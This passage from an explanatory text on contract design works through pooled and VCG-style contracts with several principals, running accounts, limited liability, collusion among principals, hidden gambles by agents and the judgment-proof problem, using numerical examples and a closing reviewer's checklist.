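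- If it may differ by a percentage, they can gain much more. With a limit of 10%, they can pay 196 if both projects succeed and 89 if only one does, and they keep 4. For any percentage, there are projects with many actions for which two principals gain by a factor close to *n*.

The difference comes from the size of the payments. In these examples, the agent's costs are so high that 10% of the payment for one success is about 9, more than the total welfare of 6. A fixed limit of 9 would allow the same contract.

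#### Private values

Bhaskar and colleagues assume that everyone knows what each outcome is worth to each principal, so their contracts give nobody a reason to report truthfully. They also assume that the principals cooperate. They cite a 2026 paper in which Lima and others found that, in a case with two actions and two outcomes, two principals who do not cooperate also prefer to share their results.

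A designer can still use pooling in a VCG contract. Suppose each of several shop owners has her own two-action project and private values. In the auction-inspired contract, an owner pays 1 on average if work is the best action on her project. If *j* owners want work, they pay *j* in total, and the agent's minimum payment is *j* / (1 − 1/2ʲ). The owners' total falls short by *j* / (2ʲ − 1), which is 1 for a single owner and 0.16 for five.

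The existence test still fails because the agent always earns some rent. But the shortfall, which an outsider could cover or the agent could deposit, is never more than 1 in total, however many owners there are. With separate payments, it would be 1 per owner.

### When the agent sees results as he goes

The agent in these models chooses all his actions at once. When projects run one after another, he usually learns how one went before he starts the next, which makes pooling less effective.

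With two projects and the payment of 2.67, an agent who works on both gains 0.67. If he idles on the first and works on the second only if the first succeeds, he gains ½ × (2.67 − 1) = 0.83, so the payment must be higher. When *j* projects remain and the payment is *P*, he gains *P* − *j* by working on all of them, and ½ × (*P* − *j* + 1) by idling on the next one and working on the rest if it succeeds. Working is at least as good if *P* ≥ *j* + 1. This condition is strictest at the start, when *j* = *k*, so the payment for *k* projects is *k* + 1 and the total rent is 1 for any number of projects.

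This is still far better than paying a rent of 1 on each project. A principal who can hide the results until the end needs to pay only 5.16 instead of 6 for five projects.

### A running account

A principal can also keep an account of what she and the agent owe each other and settle it at the end. Suppose a fund manager earns 10% of the amount by which he beats an index fund and owes 10% of any shortfall. If he is ahead by 50, behind by 30, ahead by 20 and behind by 10 in four successive years, the entries are 5, −3, 2 and −1, and he receives 3 at the end. If the principal instead paid him every year and forgave each shortfall, he would receive 7.

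If the final balance is negative, the principal forgives it, so the contract satisfies limited liability. But forgiveness weakens the agent's incentives. Suppose the account records the auction-inspired payments from the two-action example, 1 on success and −2 on failure, for a hundred projects. An agent who always works breaks even. If he idles on the first project, he succeeds half the time, and can then work on the rest and end up 1 ahead. If he fails, he can idle on the rest and have his debt forgiven. He gains at least 0.5 on average, and may do no work on the remaining 99 projects.

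Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, limit this damage by letting the principal choose in each round between hiring one of several agents and taking an outside option, such as the index fund. They credit Chassang (2013) with a similar debt scheme for a single agent.

The principal uses a selection rule with low "swap regret". This means that, looking back, she could not have done much better by replacing one agent with some other choice in every round where she had picked him. Because the outside option is always available, the agent's total results cannot be much worse than the outside option's. His balance is a fixed share of those results, so on average it cannot be very negative either:

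*average final balance ≥ −(agent's share × swap regret).*

There is then little debt to forgive. Collina and colleagues conclude that an agent who acts as if he had to pay his debts falls short of his best possible gain by at most that same amount, his share times the swap regret. For suitable selection rules, swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the distortion per round tends to zero.

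The result requires a contract that pays a fixed share of the principal's gain, an outside option worth zero, and a monotone selection rule, meaning that a better outcome never makes an agent less likely to be hired later. Under these conditions, competition for future rounds makes agents work at least as hard as they would with a guaranteed contract. Many standard rules are not monotone, but Collina and colleagues construct one that is. With it, the principal does almost as well over time as if she had hired the best agent for every round under a contract with negative payments.

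One step in the argument is weak because the bound applies to the average balance, while the principal forgives the agent's actual debt. An account that ends at 10 or −10 with equal probability has an average balance of zero, yet forgiveness is worth 5 to the agent on average. The conclusion therefore requires a selection rule that keeps regret low in nearly every run, not just on average.

The distortion may also shrink slowly. Collina and colleagues give no exact rate for swap regret. Their bound for a weaker measure of regret grows as the number of rounds to the power ¾, so the bound per round halves only when the number of rounds rises sixteenfold.

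### Contracts with an end date

In the running account, an agent who falls far behind has little reason to keep working. The principal can respond by adjusting the incentives as the contract goes on. Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve (2026) work out how she should do this in *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon*.

In their model, the agent chooses his effort at every moment and dislikes risk. Effort and good luck both raise output, and the principal sees only the output. At a fixed end date she makes one payment, which cannot be negative. Without that limit, this is the model Holmström and Milgrom published in 1987. The best contract in the 1987 model pays the agent a fixed share of output, his effort stays constant, and he can lose any amount.

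With limited liability, the key quantity is the agent's promised pay, which is what the contract is currently worth to him. It rises after good results and falls after bad ones, but it can never fall below zero because the final payment cannot be negative. If it reaches zero, the agent will be paid nothing whatever he does, so he stops working, even though his work would still be worth more than it costs.

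To make the agent work harder, the principal has to make his promised pay respond more strongly to output. But this also makes it more likely that bad luck will bring it to zero. She therefore holds back, and the model gives a simple rule for how much:

*effort = effort without limited liability × probability that promised pay stays above zero until the end.*

If that probability is 80%, the agent makes 80% of the effort he would make without the constraint.

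A fixed end date relaxes the constraint without any action by the principal. As the date approaches, there is less time for bad luck to use up the promised pay, so she can safely strengthen the incentives. For any level of promised pay above zero, effort rises towards the unconstrained level. Bovo and colleagues show that limited liability alone can make pay respond more strongly to performance near the end of a contract, a pattern often attributed to managers caring less about their reputation as they approach retirement.

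Effort does not rise on average, though, because it is proportional to the probability of survival, whose average over all possible runs stays at its starting value. In the 80% case, the agent ends up making full effort in four contracts out of five and stops working in the other one.

The agent may always stop early, but he is less likely to if his promised pay starts higher. So the principal starts it above zero, even when the agent would sign for less. Bovo and colleagues call this extra amount a "golden hello" and show that it increases with the length of the contract, because a longer contract leaves more time for bad luck. The golden hello gives an agent without savings something to lose, as a deposit would, but the principal pays for it.

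## Checking for errors, collusion and risk-taking

The contracts so far assume that the designer knows every cost and probability, that the principals report independently, and that the agent can take only the listed actions. A contract that meets every requirement under these assumptions can still fail if one of them is wrong. The two-action example, where work costs the agent 1 and always succeeds while idling succeeds half the time, shows that a small departure from the assumptions is enough to cause failure.

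### Wrong probabilities

The cheapest contract without negative payments pays 2 on success and 0 on failure. If an idle agent really succeeds 60% of the time, this contract no longer gets him to work, because he would need 2.5 on success. An agent who has bought the project for 2 still works, because he gets the full 3 on success.

Paying the minimum leaves no margin for error, because the designer finds the minimum by lowering the payments until the agent is about to switch to another action. *Ambiguous Contracts (2023)* notes that an ordinary optimal contract always leaves the agent indifferent between the intended action and some other. If the minimum is 2, a principal who pays 2.1 loses 0.1, but if she pays 1.9, the agent stops working.

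The remedy is to pay more than the minimum:

| Payment on success | The agent works if idling succeeds at most | Principal keeps, if success is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the time | 1 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 67% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | −2 |

With more than two outcomes, the designer must also decide where to add the money. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, move every payment part of the way towards the principal's value for that outcome. In the two-action example, moving halfway from the minimum payments of 2 and 0 to the values of 3 and 0 gives 2.5 and 0. At the minimum payments, the agent gains nothing by working rather than idling. If he received the principal's full values, he would gain the whole difference in welfare, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With the halfway payments, he gains 0.25.

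Bacchiocchi and colleagues assume that the agent may take any action that leaves him less than *δ* worse off than his best choice, and that the principal plans for the one that is worst for her. If all values and costs lie between 0 and 1, she loses at most 2√*δ* − *δ* by doing so, which is 0.19 for an agent who overlooks differences of 0.01. Some examples with many actions come close to this limit. *The Complexity of Contracts (2020)* uses the same adjustment to repair a contract that narrowly fails to induce an action. For example, if a payment of 1.8 on success makes idling better for the agent by 0.1, moving the payment a sixth of the way towards 3 raises it to the necessary 2.

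The designer of a VCG contract should include the margin in the existence test. If he knows that a single principal values every outcome at 1 or more, her ceiling for work is 2, which covers the minimum payment but not a payment of 2.5. For the ceiling to cover 2.5, he would have to know that she values every outcome at 1.5 or more.

Without the margin, the error also gives the principal a reason to lie. Suppose she values success at 4 and failure at 1, and her constant term is 1, so she pays 2 on success if her report calls for work and a flat 1 if it calls for idling. If idling succeeds 60% of the time, the agent idles whatever she reports. On average, she keeps 1.6 by reporting honestly and 1.8 by reporting values that call for idling.

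If the designer overestimates how often work succeeds, an agent who buys the project can still choose the right action but lose money. For example, if work succeeds only 90% of the time, he still works, but he loses 0.3 on average because the designer set the price too high. His choice also depends on his own estimates. If he wrongly believes that idling succeeds 70% of the time, he idles.

Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, simulated small random problems in which the principal knew the true probabilities and the agent did not. The principal promised higher payments than she would have to a well-informed agent, but paid out less and earned more. The agent overestimated what he would receive. A principal may therefore see nothing wrong with a contract that is bad for the agent.

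An agent who works in the two-action example never fails, so the first failure shows that the agent idled. If idling succeeds 60% of the time, a failure appears after 2.5 projects on average. When good work can also fail, the principal needs a longer record, and she can try to learn the right payments from it. This learning is slow. A result reported by Dütting and colleagues implies that, in the worst case with ten outcomes, the number of rounds must rise about 4,000-fold to halve her average loss compared with the best contract. If she uses only contracts that pay a fixed share, and compares herself with the best of those, an eightfold rise is enough. A share that is slightly too high costs her only slightly more, so she can safely err on that side.

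### Collusion among principals

A truthful contract gives no principal a reason to lie on her own, but two principals may gain by lying together. Suppose that each of two principals values success at 1.2 and failure at 0. Work is the best action, with a welfare of 1.4 against 1.2 for idling. Under the auction-inspired contract, they can report as follows:

| Reported values of success | First principal pays on success | Second principal pays on success | Agent's average gain |
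|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 and 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The agent works in every row. When the first principal raises her report, her own payment stays the same, but the second principal's falls to zero because the first principal's reported value now justifies the work by itself. The second principal can do the same for the first. If both overreport, neither gains by returning to a truthful report, so they need no side payments and little trust.

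Collusion can also lead to the wrong action. If success is worth only 0.9 to each principal, the agent should idle, and each principal would get 0.45 on average. If both report a value of 3, the agent works and each principal gets 0.9 without paying anything, but welfare falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

A single principal can get the same result by pretending to be two. If success is worth 3 to her, she pays 1 under her own name, but nothing if she signs up twice and reports 2 each time. Auction theorists call this shill bidding. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods (2017)* lists it, along with collusion, as a weakness of the VCG auction, and acknowledges that no auction can be safe from every possible group of bidders.

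Colluding bidders in an auction usually do the opposite and bid low. In the earlier painting auction, with values of 10, 7 and 4, the second bidder could bid zero. The price would fall from 7 to 4, and the winner could share the saving with her. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, prove that in VCG auctions of identical items, colluders bid either their true values or zero and never win more items than they would by bidding honestly, and that collusion raises neither welfare nor revenue.

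Whether a high or a low report from one principal reduces the other's payment depends on whether they compete. In the two-action example, both want the same outcome, so a high report from one reduces what the other pays. In the earlier example with two jobs, one principal wants job X and the other wants job Y, so they compete for the agent. If the second principal reports that job Y is worthless to her, the first pays 1 instead of 4, and the agent's gain falls from 3 to 0.

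Kudva and colleagues also prove that adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders restores expected welfare if all values are drawn independently from the same distribution. But for a shared project, more principals make the shortfall worse. With a third honest principal who values success at 1.2, nobody is pivotal and nobody pays, even without collusion.

Collusion is hard to see in the results, because the agent works and the project succeeds. It is also hard to identify from the reports. Each colluder reports a value high enough to justify the work alone, but the reports of honest principals with high values look the same. It is safer to calculate beforehand how little the principals could pay if they agreed on their reports. The existence test of Alon and colleagues already does this by finding the lowest sum of the ceilings over all possible reports.

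A contract that passes the test therefore protects the agent from collusion. Suppose two principals each value success at 2.2 and failure at 1, and the designer knows that each values every outcome at 1 or more. Under the algorithmic contract, which charges each principal her ceiling, each pays 1.4 on average. If both report 4 for success, each pays 1, for a total of 2, which is still just enough to make the agent work. Under the subsidised contract, an outsider covers the shortfall and so bears the cost of collusion. When success is worth 1.2 to each principal, collusion raises the subsidy from 1.2 to 2.

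*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) describes a different payment rule that resists collusion and balances its budget. The rule processes reports one at a time. When a report changes what another participant can expect to gain, that participant pays the reporter for any increase, and the reporter compensates that participant for any decrease. The others therefore cannot lower an honest participant's average gain, so colluders cannot profit at her expense. But the designer must know how likely each possible value is, the guarantee applies only to averages taken before people learn their values, and the payments can be negative.

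### Gambles at someone else's expense

An agent who cannot pay for a large loss has no reason to avoid it. Suppose the programmer finds a shortcut that costs him nothing. It succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise, it destroys the customer records of the only shop owner who hired him, causing damage of 10.

| Action | Welfare | Agent's gain, if paid 2 on success and 0 otherwise | Agent's gain, if he bought the project for 2 |
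|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Idle | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gamble | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

Under the contract without negative payments, the agent gambles, and the owner loses 1.2 on average. She would have kept 1.5 by paying him nothing and letting him idle. A smaller bonus does not help, because any bonus below 5 makes the gamble his best choice. Giving him a share of the proceeds does not help either, because a share protects a principal against unknown actions only if no outcome is worth less than zero.

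The buyer of the project refuses the gamble because he would lose 12 if it went wrong, the price of 2 plus the damage of 10. But if he can lose at most *L*, the gamble gives him 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × *L*, so he takes it whenever *L* is below 4. This threshold equals the shortfall from the existence test, since the minimum payment for work is now 5 and the owner's ceiling is 1 if her value might be zero.

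Gollier, Koehl and Rochet (1997), in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, study a firm that chooses how much to invest in a risky project. With limited liability, the firm always takes more risk than it would if it had to pay all its losses. Similarly, there is a threshold: if the firm's value falls below a certain level, it invests as much as it can, which they call a bet for resurrection. Their firm is risk-averse, so an agent's risk aversion does not remove the problem.

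The gamble is hard to detect because it usually looks like good work. An agent who gambles on three projects in a row has a 51% chance of three successes. In *Risking Other People's Money*, DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi connect this kind of hidden risk with the 2008 financial crisis, when trading divisions at firms such as AIG and Lehman caused huge losses. Managers earned bonuses on short-term gains, and limited liability left them with too little to lose in a rare disaster.

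#### Pay that falls as results improve

Many models also require that the agent's pay never fall as the outcome improves, so that the agent cannot gain by spoiling a good outcome. In the three-action example, where the outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7, the payments (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0) both induce moderate effort at the minimum expected payment of 1, so both are optimal in the linear programme. Under (0, 2, 0), however, an agent who gets the best outcome can spoil it until it is worth only 1, and so collect 2 every time. The principal would then lose 1 on every project.

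Dütting and colleagues point out that optimal contracts can have this defect, so a designer must check for it separately. An auction-inspired contract with one principal never has it, because each payment is the principal's value for the outcome minus a fixed amount. The condition does not prevent the gamble, since paying 2 on success and 0 otherwise satisfies it.

#### The judgment-proof problem

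Lawyers call a person "judgment proof" if he cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*) showed that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care. Shavell's example is a utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

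The liability rule affects how much wealth is needed to make someone careful. Suppose a precaution costs 0.5 and lowers the chance of 10 in damage from 20% to 10%. It prevents 1 in damage on average, so everyone should take it.

- Under strict liability, a person pays whenever he causes damage. With assets of *y*, he saves 0.1*y* by taking the precaution, so he takes it only if *y* is at least 5.
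- Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he skipped the precaution. Skipping it costs him 0.2*y*, so assets of 2.5 are enough.

Shavell proved in general that the negligence rule produces the right level of care at lower levels of wealth. A charge for destroying the customer records works like a negligence rule, because an agent who works never destroys them.

Insurance could cover the rest of the loss, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium goes toward losses he would never have had to pay. A risk-neutral person in this position buys no insurance.

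Shavell later examined two legal remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). An asset requirement can keep out careless people, but it also keeps out poor people who should take part. In the two-action example, requiring savings of 4 would exclude every programmer with less, including those who would never have found the shortcut. Compulsory insurance improves care if the insurer can observe it, for example by asking for test records, but weakens it otherwise.

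The owner can also limit the damage by keeping a backup of the records. If the backup reduces the damage to less than 2, the shortcut gives higher welfare than work, and she should want the programmer to take it.

### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who has to judge a finished contract can find most of these faults with four computations:

1. **The sign of every payment.** Include the outcomes that the intended action never produces, and every set of reports that the principals could agree on.
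2. **The agent's average gain.** Add up the principals' average payments for the best action and subtract its cost. Repeat this with reports so high that no principal is pivotal.
3. **Each principal's average gain at her lowest possible values.** If it is negative, she may refuse to sign.
4. **The agent's choice under changed probabilities.** Raise the success rate of idling, lower that of work, and add a free gamble with a rare large loss.

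The table shows these checks on three VCG contracts for one principal who values success at 4 and failure at 1. The designer knows that the principal values every outcome at 1 or more.

| Check | Auction-inspired contract | Constant term of 1 | Constant term of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments on success and failure | 1 and −2 | 2 and 0 | 2.5 and 0 |
| Agent's average gain from working | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
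| Principal's average gain if she values both outcomes at 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Agent's choice if idling succeeds 60% of the time | Work | Idle | Work |
| Agent's choice if he can also gamble | Work, if he can lose 4 or more | Gamble | Gamble |
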